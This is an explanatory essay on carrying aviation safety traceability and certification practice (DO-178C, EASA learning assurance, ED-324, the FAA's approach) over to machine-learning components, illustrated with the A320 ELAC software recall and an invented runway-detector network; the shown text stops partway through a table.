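# Adapting aviation-style safety records and fault tracing to machine learning systems

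## How safety engineers trace a failure, and what changes when software is learned

In safety engineering, traceability means keeping records that link each safety requirement, in both directions, to the design, the code or data, and the tests that fulfil it. Makers of aircraft, trains, nuclear plants and medical devices keep some version of these links. After a failure, engineers follow them backwards from the symptom to the part responsible, then forwards to everything a repair will affect. Civil aviation has one of the most developed forms of traceability, and people who want the same for machine learning tend to start from it.

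This practice does not suit machine learning well. A trained model's behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data rather than instructions a person wrote for the task, so the links cannot end at hand-written code as they usually do. Engineers and regulators have proposed three broad replacements: recording the data and training as carefully as aviation records code, measuring the finished model and limiting what it can do, or analysing the whole system around the model, including people and procedures. Judging these proposals requires some knowledge of what the original links do and exactly where they fail for a trained model.

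### Four levels and the links between them

Airborne software goes through planning, requirements, design, coding and testing, and every stage leaves a record that someone other than its author can review. The governing standard, DO-178C, dates from December 2011. According to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, the previous standard, DO-178B, had by then been the main route to regulatory approval of commercial aircraft software for about two decades.

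For the most critical software, DO-178C requires links across four levels of description, which Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, lists as system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. An invented example from a flight-control computer shows how they narrow:

- System requirement: the elevator must not move unless the pilot or the autopilot commands it.
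- High-level software requirement: in every cycle, the software compares its elevator command with the other computer's and disconnects if the two disagree.
- Low-level software requirement: the comparison function takes two values in hundredths of a degree and reports a fault if they differ by more than 50 in three cycles running.
- Source code: the dozen or so lines that do this.

The low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from it alone, but trained models have no such requirement.

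A reviewer follows the links in both directions, checking that every system requirement leads to some code and some test, and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement. Code without a requirement is "extraneous", and Zietsman notes that it counts as a certification finding even when it works correctly. If nobody asked for the code, probably nobody has considered what harm it could do.

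Engineers base tests on the requirements. Jama Software, which sells traceability tools, describes links from high-level requirements to test cases and the software architecture, and from low-level requirements to test cases and source code. Engineers run these tests and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. At the strictest level, the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. This inference works only because the tests come from the requirements, since anyone can write a test just to make a line run. George Romanski of the certification firm Verocel argues in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* that the tests for coverage should come from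 low-level requirements, since these describe the intended behaviour.

NASA has a similar rule, *SWE-052*, which also requires links from software requirements to system hazards and recorded defects. When a test fails, an engineer can trace it to the requirement, and then to the hazard that the requirement guards against. NASA notes that when someone changes a requirement, the same links help identify the design, code, tests and documents that the change affects.

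### Levels, failure rates and fault trees

How much of this work software needs depends on the worst harm its failure could cause. Aviation grades the required rigour in assurance levels from A, the strictest, to E.

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Target for that failure, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: may destroy the aircraft | below one in a billion |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin | below one in ten million |
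| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin | below one in 100,000 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | below one in 1,000 |
| E | No safety effect | none |

According to leocamello's *DO-178C Traceability*, a safety assessment of the whole aircraft, rather than the software team, sets the software's level. The rates in the last column come from guidance that European and American regulators apply to large aeroplanes.

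A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years, so no test campaign can demonstrate the top figure directly. Nor does the figure apply to software as such. It applies to a failure of the aircraft's systems, such as loss of elevator control, and DO-178C assigns no failure rate to code. What level A demands is more evidence about how people built and checked the software, in the expectation that few dangerous errors will survive. (Whether the safety record of certified software bears this out is a question of its own.)

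Engineers use fault trees to connect the failure of a part to the target for the aircraft. A fault tree starts from a bad event, such as "elevator moves without a command", and works down through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must all happen at once, and roughly add them when any one failure is enough. For example, if each of two computers independently fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the elevator moves without a command only when both fail in the same hour, the chance is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times better than the target. If a single fault also brings both computers down together once in ten million hours, the total rises to about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times worse than the target. Identical software in both computers is the classic source of such a shared fault, which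 is a large part of why engineers trace software so closely instead of relying on duplication.

Failure mode and effects analysis works in the other direction, starting from a single part. The engineer lists the ways the part can fail (a memory cell flips from 0 to 1, a wire breaks), what each failure would do to the computer, the elevator and the aircraft, and how anyone would notice.

All of this helps an airline with an aircraft at the gate only if someone knows which version of each part is installed in it. Configuration control keeps track of this. Every unit and software version has a part number, and nobody may swap one for another without approval.

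### From one pitch-down to six thousand aircraft

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark, pitched down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet of height and there were 22 minor injuries, according to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reposted as *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, adds that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably happened during a switchover between elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

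Tracing the failure one step back from the symptom was easy. According to the maintenance report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, flight-recorder data pointed to ELAC number 2, mechanics replaced it, and the system passed its tests. The ELACs then went to their manufacturer, Thales, for examination in front of NTSB investigators. Meanwhile, Airbus assessed the flight-control architecture and raised a concern about the ELAC software's design.

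Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the alert sent to airlines on 28 November, narrowed the problem to ELAC B hardware running software standard L104 when exposed to solar flares. Earlier software for ELAC B was not vulnerable, nor was any software for the other hardware type, ELAC E. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

Airbus had operators return to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight. A mechanic reads the part number of each of the two computers; 3945129118 or 3945128224 means L104. If the unit and the aircraft allow it, the mechanic loads the older software and reads the number again to confirm; otherwise the mechanic replaces the computer. Airbus allowed three hours of labour. EASA, the European regulator, and the FAA, its American counterpart, made the change mandatory on the same day. On 1 December,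 Airbus (2025) said that around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and fewer than 100 still had to be modified. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), its order covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, but only about 550 had a configuration that might need the fix.

It took four weeks to trace an event lasting a few seconds to one software version, and a few more days to correct nearly every aircraft that carried it. But nobody has publicly traced the event to a faulty line of code or a faulty requirement. Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, still described the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue,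 Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, experts dispute whether the root cause was radiation or the switchover itself.

*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) gives a plausible account of how a software update could make a computer vulnerable to radiation. A high-energy particle can flip one bit in a memory cell or a processor register. Error-correcting memory catches some of these flips, but not those inside the processor. The main defence is to have several channels do the same calculation and outvote the one that goes wrong. Software can add further protection. On the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it. An update that introduces new data without such protection creates a vulnerability that the old version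 did not have. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 did something like this, but says that this is a guess.

AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* reports that Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. In the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Peter Ladkin found it baffling that further development had made a working design worse. Sometimes investigators do trace a failure to a part. After another A320 pitched without a command in March 1996, the NTSB found an open circuit in the electrical wiring.

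The A320 action is a useful precedent for machine learning because going back to L103+ did not require understanding the fault. It required version numbers, a record of which aircraft had which version, and an older version with a good history. A developer of trained models can have all three. The next step, producing a corrected version, is harder to copy. Under DO-178C, engineers can work through a finite list of the requirements and lines that changed between L103+ and L104, each with a recorded reason. Two versions of a trained model may differ in every weight, with no recorded reason for any of the changes.

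### A detector for runways

A camera in the nose of an aircraft films the approach, and a neural network locates the runway's four corners in each image. The network learned to do this; nobody wrote it line by line. A pilot's display or an autopilot could use the corner positions to check whether the aircraft is on the right path.

The input is a long list of numbers, the brightness values of the pixels. A neuron takes some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

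output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each layer of neurons feeds into the next. The final layer, which doesn't apply the cut-off at zero, outputs a horizontal and a vertical position for each of the four corners, eight numbers in all. A network for this job might have millions of weights. They start as random numbers, so the network's first answers are nonsense.

Training fixes that. People collect images of many approaches and mark the true corners on each. The training program runs an image through the network and computes a loss L, for instance the squared distance between the network's corners and the marked ones. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the slope ∂L/∂w, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The program moves each weight a small step the other way:

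w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The program then repeats this on more images, often hundreds of thousands of times.

A model with a single weight can show what training produces. The model predicts the horizontal position of one corner as w·x, where x is a measurement taken from the image. In picture one, x is 400 and the corner is at pixel 200. In picture two, x is 300 and the corner is at pixel 165. If w starts at 0.525, the model puts the first corner at 210, ten pixels off, so the loss is 100 and the slope is 2 × 10 × 400 = 8,000. With η at one millionth, the weight drops to 0.517 and the prediction improves to 206.8. For picture two, the new weight gives a prediction of 155.1, which is 9.9 too low, and the same calculation raises the weight to about 0.523. This undoes most of the gain on picture one. With smaller and smaller steps, the weight settles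 at 0.518, the best single value for the pair, but the prediction is still about 7 pixels too high for picture one and about 10 too low for picture two.

A real network has enough weights to fit its training images far more closely. But training still sets each weight as a compromise among all the images, and the network makes errors on images outside the training set.

### Where the links stop

Only part of the DO-178C chain can be built for the runway detector. A system requirement might specify corner positions to within a set number of pixels, in daylight, on paved runways. The source code that runs the network can also have perfectly good low-level requirements, since it does little more than multiply and add. But the same code with different weights would find tumours or faces. The weights are what make it a runway detector, and no low-level requirement corresponds to any of them. Nobody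 can write "weight 1,204,331 shall be 0.0172" and justify that value from the level above.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describe the same break between requirements and software in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They write that an ML system's intended behaviour comes from training rather than from "shall" statements, and that people cannot interpret the weights well enough to link them to requirements. For the runway detector, example images take the place of written requirements. Engineers use a neural network for this task because no one has a complete written definition of what a runway looks like from the air.

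Coverage also fails rather badly for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can reach 100% coverage. A single photograph of a runway would be enough. In ordinary software, code that never runs during testing suggests that a test or a requirement is missing. A stricter measure for networks could, for example, count only the neurons that gave an output above zero, but a neuron that stays at zero throughout the tests doesn't indicate anything in particular, because nobody attached a requirement to it.

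Repair also changes when software is learned. Suppose the detector misplaces the runway at dusk when the tarmac is wet. In ordinary software, an engineer would expect to find a wrong threshold or an unhandled case, fix it, and use the links to see what else to retest. The detector may have no such place to fix. As with the one-weight model, the code can be free of bugs and the training can work as designed, yet the answer can still be wrong on some fraction of images. The usual remedy is to add dusk images and train again, but retraining adjusts weights throughout the model, so performance at noon may change too. In slides on the standard it is drafting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE treats safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This departs from an approach in which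 every known error can be traced to a specific place.

The same committee's 2021 Statement of Concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, reviewed whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems were compatible with machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it found the traditional methods insufficient on their own. The committee's 2025 slides summarize the gap in three points. The design is based on data instead of engineering knowledge, people cannot directly understand the resulting design, and the machine-produced low-level design does not trace directly to functional needs.

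### Randomness, opacity and missing parts

The committee was right to list understanding and traceability separately, because people often confuse them with each other and with randomness. Zietsman, for instance, argues that aviation's requirements don't work for AI systems because those systems are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can give different outputs.

Once the runway detector is trained and its weights are fixed, it applies the same arithmetic to every image, so the same image gives the same corners every time. Many chatbots, by contrast, pick each word partly by chance. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the outputs of models like the detector are "neither random nor unpredictable". They also warn that moving a model from the training computers to the smaller ones on an aircraft can introduce subtle discrepancies, but engineers know how to control for that. Zietsman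 also quotes a statement in an early EASA report on neural networks that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". That seems correct, but a statistical link does not imply that the trained network's output varies.

Randomness does not rule out traceability, either. A program that waits a random time before resending a message behaves differently on every run, but engineers can still trace each line of its code to a requirement, including the line that draws the random number.

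Opacity is a separate issue from whether engineers can trace a failure to one part. JetBlue's mechanics could replace ELAC 2 without understanding its internals, because it was a separate part with a known job. The one-weight model is deterministic, and anyone with a pencil can follow its whole calculation, but that doesn't help them trace the ten-pixel error on picture two to a separate part, because the model's only weight is equally responsible for every other answer it gives.

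Each problem calls for different work. Engineers can remove randomness by fixing the settings that cause it. Research on what neurons represent may reduce opacity, and may even reveal parts inside a network that nobody designed. Finding such parts would help with diagnosis, but there would still be no requirement that called for them. EASA's "learning assurance", the planned checks for errors in data and training, begins with the images, the labels and the training run, which do have a recorded origin.

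## Recording the data and the training in place of the code

People can document the steps that produced the runway detector's weights. Someone flew an approach on a certain day with a certain camera, someone else marked the runway's corners in each image, and a training program with known settings fitted the weights. EASA wants companies to control all of this as strictly as they control requirements and code under DO-178C. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that this is because a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

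Aviation already relies on evidence of careful work for its most critical software, because testing alone can't show that the software is safe enough. People make errors in data and training too, and reviewers can find many of them before the system flies. For example, an annotator may mark the wrong end of the runway, a script that shrinks the images may shift every label by four pixels, or the team may collect no data in winter. Someone who only tests the finished model can easily miss such errors, because the test images often come from the same collection and have the same faults. A model that learned shifted labels will get an excellent score if the test labels are shifted in the same way.

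EASA calls the required work learning assurance. Its March 2024 concept paper defines this as the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and handles new inputs. The definition covers errors in the process, but a model can still give wrong answers after a faultless process, as the one-weight model did when it was ten pixels off on its second picture.

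### From a V to a W

Engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side, testing each level against the requirements opposite it. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops camera systems for aircraft, added a second V for learned components, making a W. EASA describes its joint report with Daedalean as a first major step in defining learning assurance.

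The first V ends with a trained model that has passed its tests on the developers' computers. The second starts from that model and ends with a version that has passed its tests on the aircraft's own computer. The rest of the system still goes through the ordinary process. A diagram in EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, shows the W overlapping the usual V and the safety assessment.

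| Step | Records it leaves | What they link to |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the component | Numbered requirements; parameters and ranges of the operating domain | System requirements and safety assessment |
| Data requirements | Required coverage, accuracy, origin and labelling rules | Operating-domain parameters |
| Collection and labelling | Images, labels and a log of every change to them | Data requirements and original recordings |
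| Separation into sets | Lists of training, validation and test images | Labelled images and independence rules |
| Training | Settings, training curves and the trained model | Training-set version and learning requirements |
| Verification | Test results and analyses of stability and robustness | Component requirements and test-set version |
| Conversion | Converted model and a list of every transformation | Trained-model version |
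| Second verification | Results on the aircraft's computer, with differences explained | First results, component requirements and safety assessment |

The applicant, the company seeking approval, first writes a plan for all this. It then keeps the collected data, the three image sets and the tools that transformed the data under configuration control, as an airline does with the part numbers of its computers.

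### What "low sun" means in images

Suppose a system requirement is that, in daylight, including low sun, the runway detector must place all four corners within 5 pixels in at least 98 of 100 images. Before anyone can collect images for "low sun", they have to decide how low the sun must be and whether its position relative to the camera matters.

EASA has the applicant describe the operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system, with parameters such as place, weather and light. The operational design domain (ODD) covers the learned component in finer detail and adds parameters such as the camera's contrast or blur from vibration. Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the ODD parameters and must "trace them to the corresponding parameters pertaining to the OD". The ranges can differ. For example, an aircraft may fly in heavier rain than its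 detector can handle, so the ODD would have a narrower range for rain than the OD.

A team might turn low sun into these data requirements, with invented numbers:

- **Sun height:** 0 to 10 degrees above the horizon, in two bands of 5 degrees.
- **Sun direction:** ahead of the aircraft, to the side, or behind.
- **Distance:** 0.5 to 5 kilometres from the runway, in three bands.
- **Coverage:** at least 500 training images for each of the 18 combinations of height, direction and distance, from at least ten runways.
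- **Surface:** at least 2,000 of the low-sun images show a wet runway.
- **Labels:** two people mark each corner separately, and a third settles any difference above 2 pixels.
- **Origin:** every image keeps its flight number, camera serial number, time and position, from which the team calculates where the sun was.

That makes at least 9,000 training images for low sun alone. EASA's objective DA-04 lists the properties that data requirements must cover, including accuracy, completeness, labelling rules and "the traceability of the data from their origin to their final operation". Objective DM-01 requires the applicant to "identify data sources and collect data in accordance with the defined ODD".

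Nothing in the system requirement makes the figure 500 instead of 400. EASA accepts that some data and training requirements don't trace to a higher-level requirement, and calls these "derived". The applicant has to justify them and pass them to the people doing the safety assessment. DO-178C treats derived requirements the same way.

Labelling needs a rule for whether to mark a runway's corners at the landing threshold or at the start of the pavement. On some runways the threshold lies well beyond the start of the pavement, so without a rule two careful annotators could mark corners dozens of pixels apart. If half the labels follow each reading, the model will learn a compromise that is wrong under both. An applicant can send the labelling to a contractor, but must then set the quality standard the contractor has to meet.

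After that, the team crops, rescales and cleans the images. EASA asks for "unambiguous traceability from the data sets to the source data, including intermediate data", and for every operation to be reproducible, so that anyone can rerun the scripts on the original recording and get the same training image. A team short of low-sun images may also add mirrored copies or computer-generated scenes, though EASA prefers a test set of mostly real images. Mirrored copies increase the number of images without adding any runways, which is one reason to count both.

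EASA suggests counting images per combination as one way to check whether a data set is complete. This works well for three parameters. With ten parameters in five bands each, there are nearly ten million combinations, and 500 images for each would come to almost five billion. For the tests, EASA suggests covering every pair of parameters instead. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, which gives 1,125 combinations of bands, and every image counts towards 45 of them. However, testing pairs can miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions are present at once.

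Some relevant features of the data cannot be captured by parameters. EASA concedes that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images". Its concept paper reports from the MLEAP project that completeness must be judged case by case, with several methods and, in most cases, a lot of expert judgement. The analogy with code is weaker here, because a reviewer can check that every requirement leads to some code but has no comparable way to check that the list of parameters is complete.

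### Training, testing and the missing guarantee

Under Objective DM-06, the applicant divides the data "into three separate data sets". The team uses the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to choose between versions trained with different settings. It holds back the test set until both steps are done. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no data point from the test set to appear in the other two. With video, a sensible team would go further and put all footage of a given runway in the same set, since two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical.

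Before training starts, the team writes down the network design, the loss function, the step size, how it will choose the random starting weights, the computers and software it will use, and the performance it expects (objective LM-02). Training then produces curves that show how the loss fell. The applicant must also give evidence that the training is reproducible, and analyse how much the result depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights or a few wrong labels. If five runs that differ only in their starting weights miss between 2% and 9% of runways in low sun, a reader can learn little about the training process from a record of the best run.

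Verification covers ordinary performance, small disturbances such as sensor noise, and adverse conditions such as fog and snow. It also includes images from outside the operating domain and images chosen to mislead the model. If the detector fails, the team goes back to the data or the settings. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, because a team that has studied the failures and collected images to fix them can no longer treat the test images as unseen and needs new ones.

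The most ambitious objective is LM-04, "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap G is the difference between the error rate during development and the error rate in service. A bound promises that, with probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap stays below some value. One classic bound, which EASA quotes, is:

G < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training images, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of models is. It is roughly the largest number of examples the family could fit whatever their labels were. If d is one million, which is modest for a network with millions of weights, and δ is 5%, ten million training images guarantee only that the two error rates differ by less than 55 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of less than one point takes about 124 billion images. EASA admits that for large models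 such bounds are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data".

Computing the bound from the test set avoids this problem, because the model's flexibility no longer matters there. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, a gap of one percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 15,000 test images. That is feasible, but the images have to be independent of each other and come from the same mix of conditions as the flights. Only the data records can show whether they meet these conditions. I think this is the best technical argument for EASA's approach, since the test score alone can't show that the test set was the wrong one.

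### From the trained model to the aircraft's computer

The model that flies differs slightly from the one that passed these tests. Engineers freeze the weights, remove the parts used only in training, convert the file to another format and often switch to less precise numbers that a small computer can process quickly. In the one-weight model, the trained weight was 0.518. If the aircraft's computer stores weights in steps of 1/128, the nearest value is 66/128, or 0.515625, and the prediction for picture one moves from 207.2 to 206.25, almost a full pixel. A real network rounds millions of numbers, and the resulting errors pass through many layers and may cancel out or add up.

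Evidence about the trained model therefore doesn't automatically apply to the converted one. Under objective IMP-06, the applicant must verify that conversion "has not adversely altered the defined model properties". EASA also requires the applicant to run the test set again on the aircraft's computer. The two versions could each miss 2% of the test images but not the same ones, so a careful team also compares their outputs image by image, against a tolerance it set beforehand.

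Even then, the comparison covers only the images in the test set. EASA expects applicants to need additional techniques, such as formal methods, which can prove something about a whole range of inputs. For the one-weight model, if the measurement x never exceeds 800, the two versions can never differ by more than (0.518 − 0.515625) × 800 = 1.9 pixels, even on images outside the test set. Such proofs are much harder for deep networks. In its discussion of robustness, EASA says that formal methods still appear limited to local evaluations.

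Pruning, which deletes weights to save memory, goes beyond conversion and can alter the model's behaviour, so the applicant has to assess it as part of training and verification.

The old chain of links works rather well for this half of the W. The trained model specifies exactly what the converted model should output for any image, much as a low-level requirement specifies what a piece of code should do, so EASA has applicants use the existing software guidance here. The main exception is hardware such as graphics processors, whose timing is hard to predict and which existing guidance doesn't fully cover.

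### Tracing a missed runway

Suppose the detector is in service and misses a wet runway at dusk. The aircraft has saved the image and the model's version number, which engineers use to identify the one training set behind that version. They work out from the time and the aircraft's position that the sun was 4 degrees above the horizon and almost straight ahead.

They search the training set for similar images. It has 1,620 images with the sun ahead and below 5 degrees, more than the required 1,500. It also has 2,150 low-sun images of wet runways, again more than required. But only six images have all three conditions, and all six show the same runway.

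Checking pairs of conditions would not have caught this. The dataset has 640 images with a wet runway and the sun ahead, but in nearly all of them the sun is above 5 degrees. It also has 900 images with a wet runway and the sun below 5 degrees, but in nearly all of them the sun is behind or to the side. The data met every requirement, so the gap is in the requirements, none of which covered images in which water reflects a low sun straight into the camera.

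The team then uses the links to plan the repair. It adds a requirement for 500 such images from ten runways, collects and labels them, and sets aside new test images. It then retrains the model and repeats the verification and conversion, for noon as well as dusk.

Lineage is even more useful for tracing forward from bad data to the models trained on it. If a reviewer discovers that one contractor marked the wrong threshold on 2,000 images, the records show which training sets include those images, which models learned from them and which aircraft carry those models. The operators can go back to an earlier version the same day, as they did with the A320's L104 software, even if they don't know whether the bad labels have caused any wrong answers.

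### Which data made the model, and which data caused the error

The main objection to this approach is that lineage shows which data trained the model, not which data caused a given output. Every image in the training set contributed to every weight. Having only six wet-runway images is a plausible cause, but the lens may have been dirty, or this network may be unable to learn to see through glare from any number of images. An engineer who searches a large data set for unusual gaps will usually find one, whether or not it caused the error.

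To test whether the gap in the training data mattered, the team could train ten models with 500 extra images of wet runways in low sun, and ten with 500 extra images of something else. If the miss rate under those conditions falls from 20% to 4% in the first group and barely changes in the second, the gap very probably mattered. This would be decent evidence about a class of images, but it wouldn't trace one wrong output to particular training images, which would take different methods.

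EASA has two replies. One is explainability, which it defines as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results. For developers and investigators, one aim is to "establish causal relationships between the input and the output of the model". In the example, such a tool might show that the detector had followed the edge of the glare instead of the edge of the runway. That would help the engineers decide what to search for in the data. But it connects the output only to the image in front of the camera, so it does not answer the objection, which is about the images used in training.

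The other reply is to limit the harm. EASA acknowledges that "we may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'", and that applicants may have to deal with the remaining risk by other means. It also requires the component to detect inputs from outside its operating domain. That safeguard would not have helped at dusk, because a wet runway in low sun was inside the declared domain, though the data covered it poorly. Catching the error would take a separate check on the detector's output.

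So the objection holds for tracing a single failure back to its cause, and EASA's replies work around it more than they answer it. It is a much weaker argument against keeping the records, because finding faulty labels, identifying the affected aircraft and testing whether new data fixes a weakness all depend on lineage but don't require finding the cause of a specific output.

Arguably, a more serious weakness is that good data does not guarantee good behaviour. Code that meets a correct low-level requirement does the right thing, but a data set can meet all of its requirements and still produce a model that misses runways. The data requirements are educated guesses about what training needs, and only tests of the model can show whether the guesses were good enough. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, adds that how to achieve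 EASA's objectives "remains an open question", because EASA doesn't specify tools or processes. The American FAA is more generally sceptical of process-based standards for machine learning.

Lineage records may also be incomplete from the start, because developers of vision systems often begin with a network that someone else trained on other images and then retrain it for their own task. EASA allows this, and for ready-made models it lets the applicant rely on the supplier's documentation for several of the training objectives. It also wants the applicant to analyse and deactivate functions that the new system doesn't use. That instruction is clear for code, but in a network the weights that once helped to recognise cats may now help to find the edge of a runway, so it isn't obvious what to deactivate.

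### Why the first standard stops at level C

EASA's objectives set out what an applicant has to show, and the detailed industry standard for showing it will be ED-324, which SAE International publishes as ARP6983. Its central concept is the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models plus the data processing they need to run, in hardware or software, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". For the runway detector, that includes the code that crops and rescales each camera image. Grouping this code with the model makes sense because a scaling bug and a badly trained model can produce the same error in the runway's position. In the slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, the constituent is also where conventional development ends and the machine learning process begins.

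The first issue of the standard covers only components up to level C, whose failure would at worst cause a significant loss of safety margin, so applicants can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. The committee describes this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. EASA set the same limit for airborne systems in its 2024 paper, citing limited operational experience and a lack of accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It also ruled out, for now, lowering the level of an item inside the learned component.

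In practice the limit depends on the use. A runway detector that gives pilots an extra cross-check might fit within level C, but one that guides an airliner's landing in fog, with nothing to catch its errors, would not.

The standard's first issue is also limited to offline supervised learning. In supervised learning, every training example has a label, so reviewers can compare the model's answers with the right ones. Unsupervised learning has no labels in training, and EASA would initially accept it only at level D. "Offline" means the weights are fixed before approval. If a detector kept learning in flight, its records would soon be out of date, and detectors with the same part number could behave differently on different aircraft.

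Daedalean's PilotEye is an example of what fits under the ceiling. It uses a neural network to spot other aircraft in camera images and warn the pilot. AOPA, the American pilots' association, describes it as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance systems that also looks for birds, gliders and parachutes. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (June 2025) reported that the company was seeking level C certification from the FAA and EASA, had completed two of four audits and expected to finish by the end of the year.

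### Where the rules stand

The first binding step came in April 2022, after companies proposed building neural networks into aircraft systems. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) supplemented the rules for small aeroplanes with a special condition, an extra requirement for designs that existing rules don't adequately cover. Under it, applicants must comply with every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper, which was otherwise only guidance.

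General rules are taking longer. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

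The proposal is a general framework. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to individual aviation domains. In September 2026, Ryan still described the second proposal as a future step.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

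ED-324 is late. An earlier version of the working group's EUROCAE page gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot to work through. The newer version, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases, which applicants will need to turn the objectives into procedures, are due in June 2027.

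## Measuring the finished model and limiting what it can do

Good data doesn't guarantee a good detector, so one response is to focus less on how a company made the detector and more on measuring the detector itself. The FAA leans this way. It has some direct experience of the problem from research it did with Daedalean. Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* reports that this research included flight tests of a neural network that used a camera to provide landing guidance.

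### The case for judging the product

The five training runs had the same images, labels, settings and signatures, but the resulting models missed between 2% and 9% of runways in low sun. A tester with a good set of images can tell the best model from the worst, which an auditor can't do from the data and training records alone.

Process evidence is also weaker when software is learned. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that learning breaks the links between requirements and implementation. Testing the outputs doesn't depend on those links. The roadmap suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by more tests of the system and the aircraft.

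Pham (2025), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, argues more generally that a component's requirements come from the system around it, not from the developer's choice of method, so verification shouldn't depend on the method either. If the aircraft needs runway corners to within 5 pixels, that requirement applies equally to a neural network and to hand-written code that looks for straight edges. Pham advises the FAA on AI, though the slides offer only "an engineering perspective". The AIA, the trade association of American aerospace manufacturers, also wants the same safety requirements for systems that do equivalent jobs.

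Measuring the finished model also has practical advantages. Someone who distrusts the developer can repeat a measurement, and a tester can measure a network that another company began training, even if the records of that early training are incomplete.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324, the draft industry standard, emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics and then show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The examples in the last column are invented.

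| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Average corner error on the marked images |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operating domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Corner positions on runways, and whatever the detector outputs over a motorway |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of the error in use | Share of new images with a corner more than 5 pixels out |
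| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence interval for that share |
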